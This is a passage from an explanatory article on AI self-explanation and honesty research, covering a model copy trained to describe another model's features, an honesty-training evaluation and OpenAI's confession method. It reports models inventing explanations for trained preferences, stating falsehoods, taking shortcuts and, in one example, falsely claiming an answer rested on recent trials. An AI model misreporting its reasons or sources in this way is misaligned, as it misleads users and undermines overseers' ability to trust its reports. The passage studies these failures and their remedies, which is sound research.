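The copy's descriptions of 1,550 features left out of training scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions. An untrained model scored 40, and a method that reused the description of the most similar training feature scored 59. The researchers also tested the copy on whole activations, which are harder because they mix many features. This test measured how well a description predicted where the activation pattern would appear. The trained copy scored 50, only a little above the untrained model's 43.

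Qwen3-8B, trained to explain Llama in the same way, scored 70 on the features and 21 on the whole activations. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with different weights, explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as the copy did. A larger Llama model also did much better when the researchers first taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. The advantage may therefore come from having a similar internal format, which closely related models can also have. Karvonen's group found no advantage for self-prediction when they trained Llama and Qwen to predict each other's behaviour.

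Training changes the copy's weights but not the original model's, so the copy learns to explain the original rather than itself. A product could use the original to answer and the trained copy to explain, but readers should then know that the explanation comes from a different model.

### Honesty training and confessions

A more general remedy is to train a model to be honest, in the hope that it will also be honest about its reasons and sources. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Anthropic in five settings where models make statements they seem to know are false. In one, a model had learned to favour certain things, such as chocolate in recipes, and to make up explanations for doing so.

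The best training method used examples of honest replies to users who encouraged deception. None of the examples came from the five test settings, but the average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. There is better evidence that this method works on cases outside its training than there is for most of the other remedies, although about a third of the answers were still dishonest even with the added prompts.

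Honesty training can help only if the model has a more accurate account to give. Wang and colleagues define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, but Claude may have had no better account of its arithmetic when it described carrying the one. Similarly, if a chatbot can't tell whether it used the Cochrane review, honesty training won't make its account of its sources more accurate.

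OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), explain that the model writes a second text after its answer, called the confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. Admitting misbehaviour does not reduce the reward for the first answer. The researchers hypothesise that models will learn to confess as honestly as they can.

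For example, a chatbot might tell a user that its answer about zinc was "based on recent trials", then confess that it had not run a search. A grader could check that confession against the log and reward it correctly.

*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a response on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the method can reveal problems a human would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements will go unnoticed, but doubts that this will last. If a confession reports no problems, checking it is as hard as checking the original answer.

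A grader who reads only the chatbot's log can't tell whether a retrieved review produced the answer or the chatbot cited it because it fit. The grader therefore can't tell whether a confession about using the review is true, or whether to reward it.
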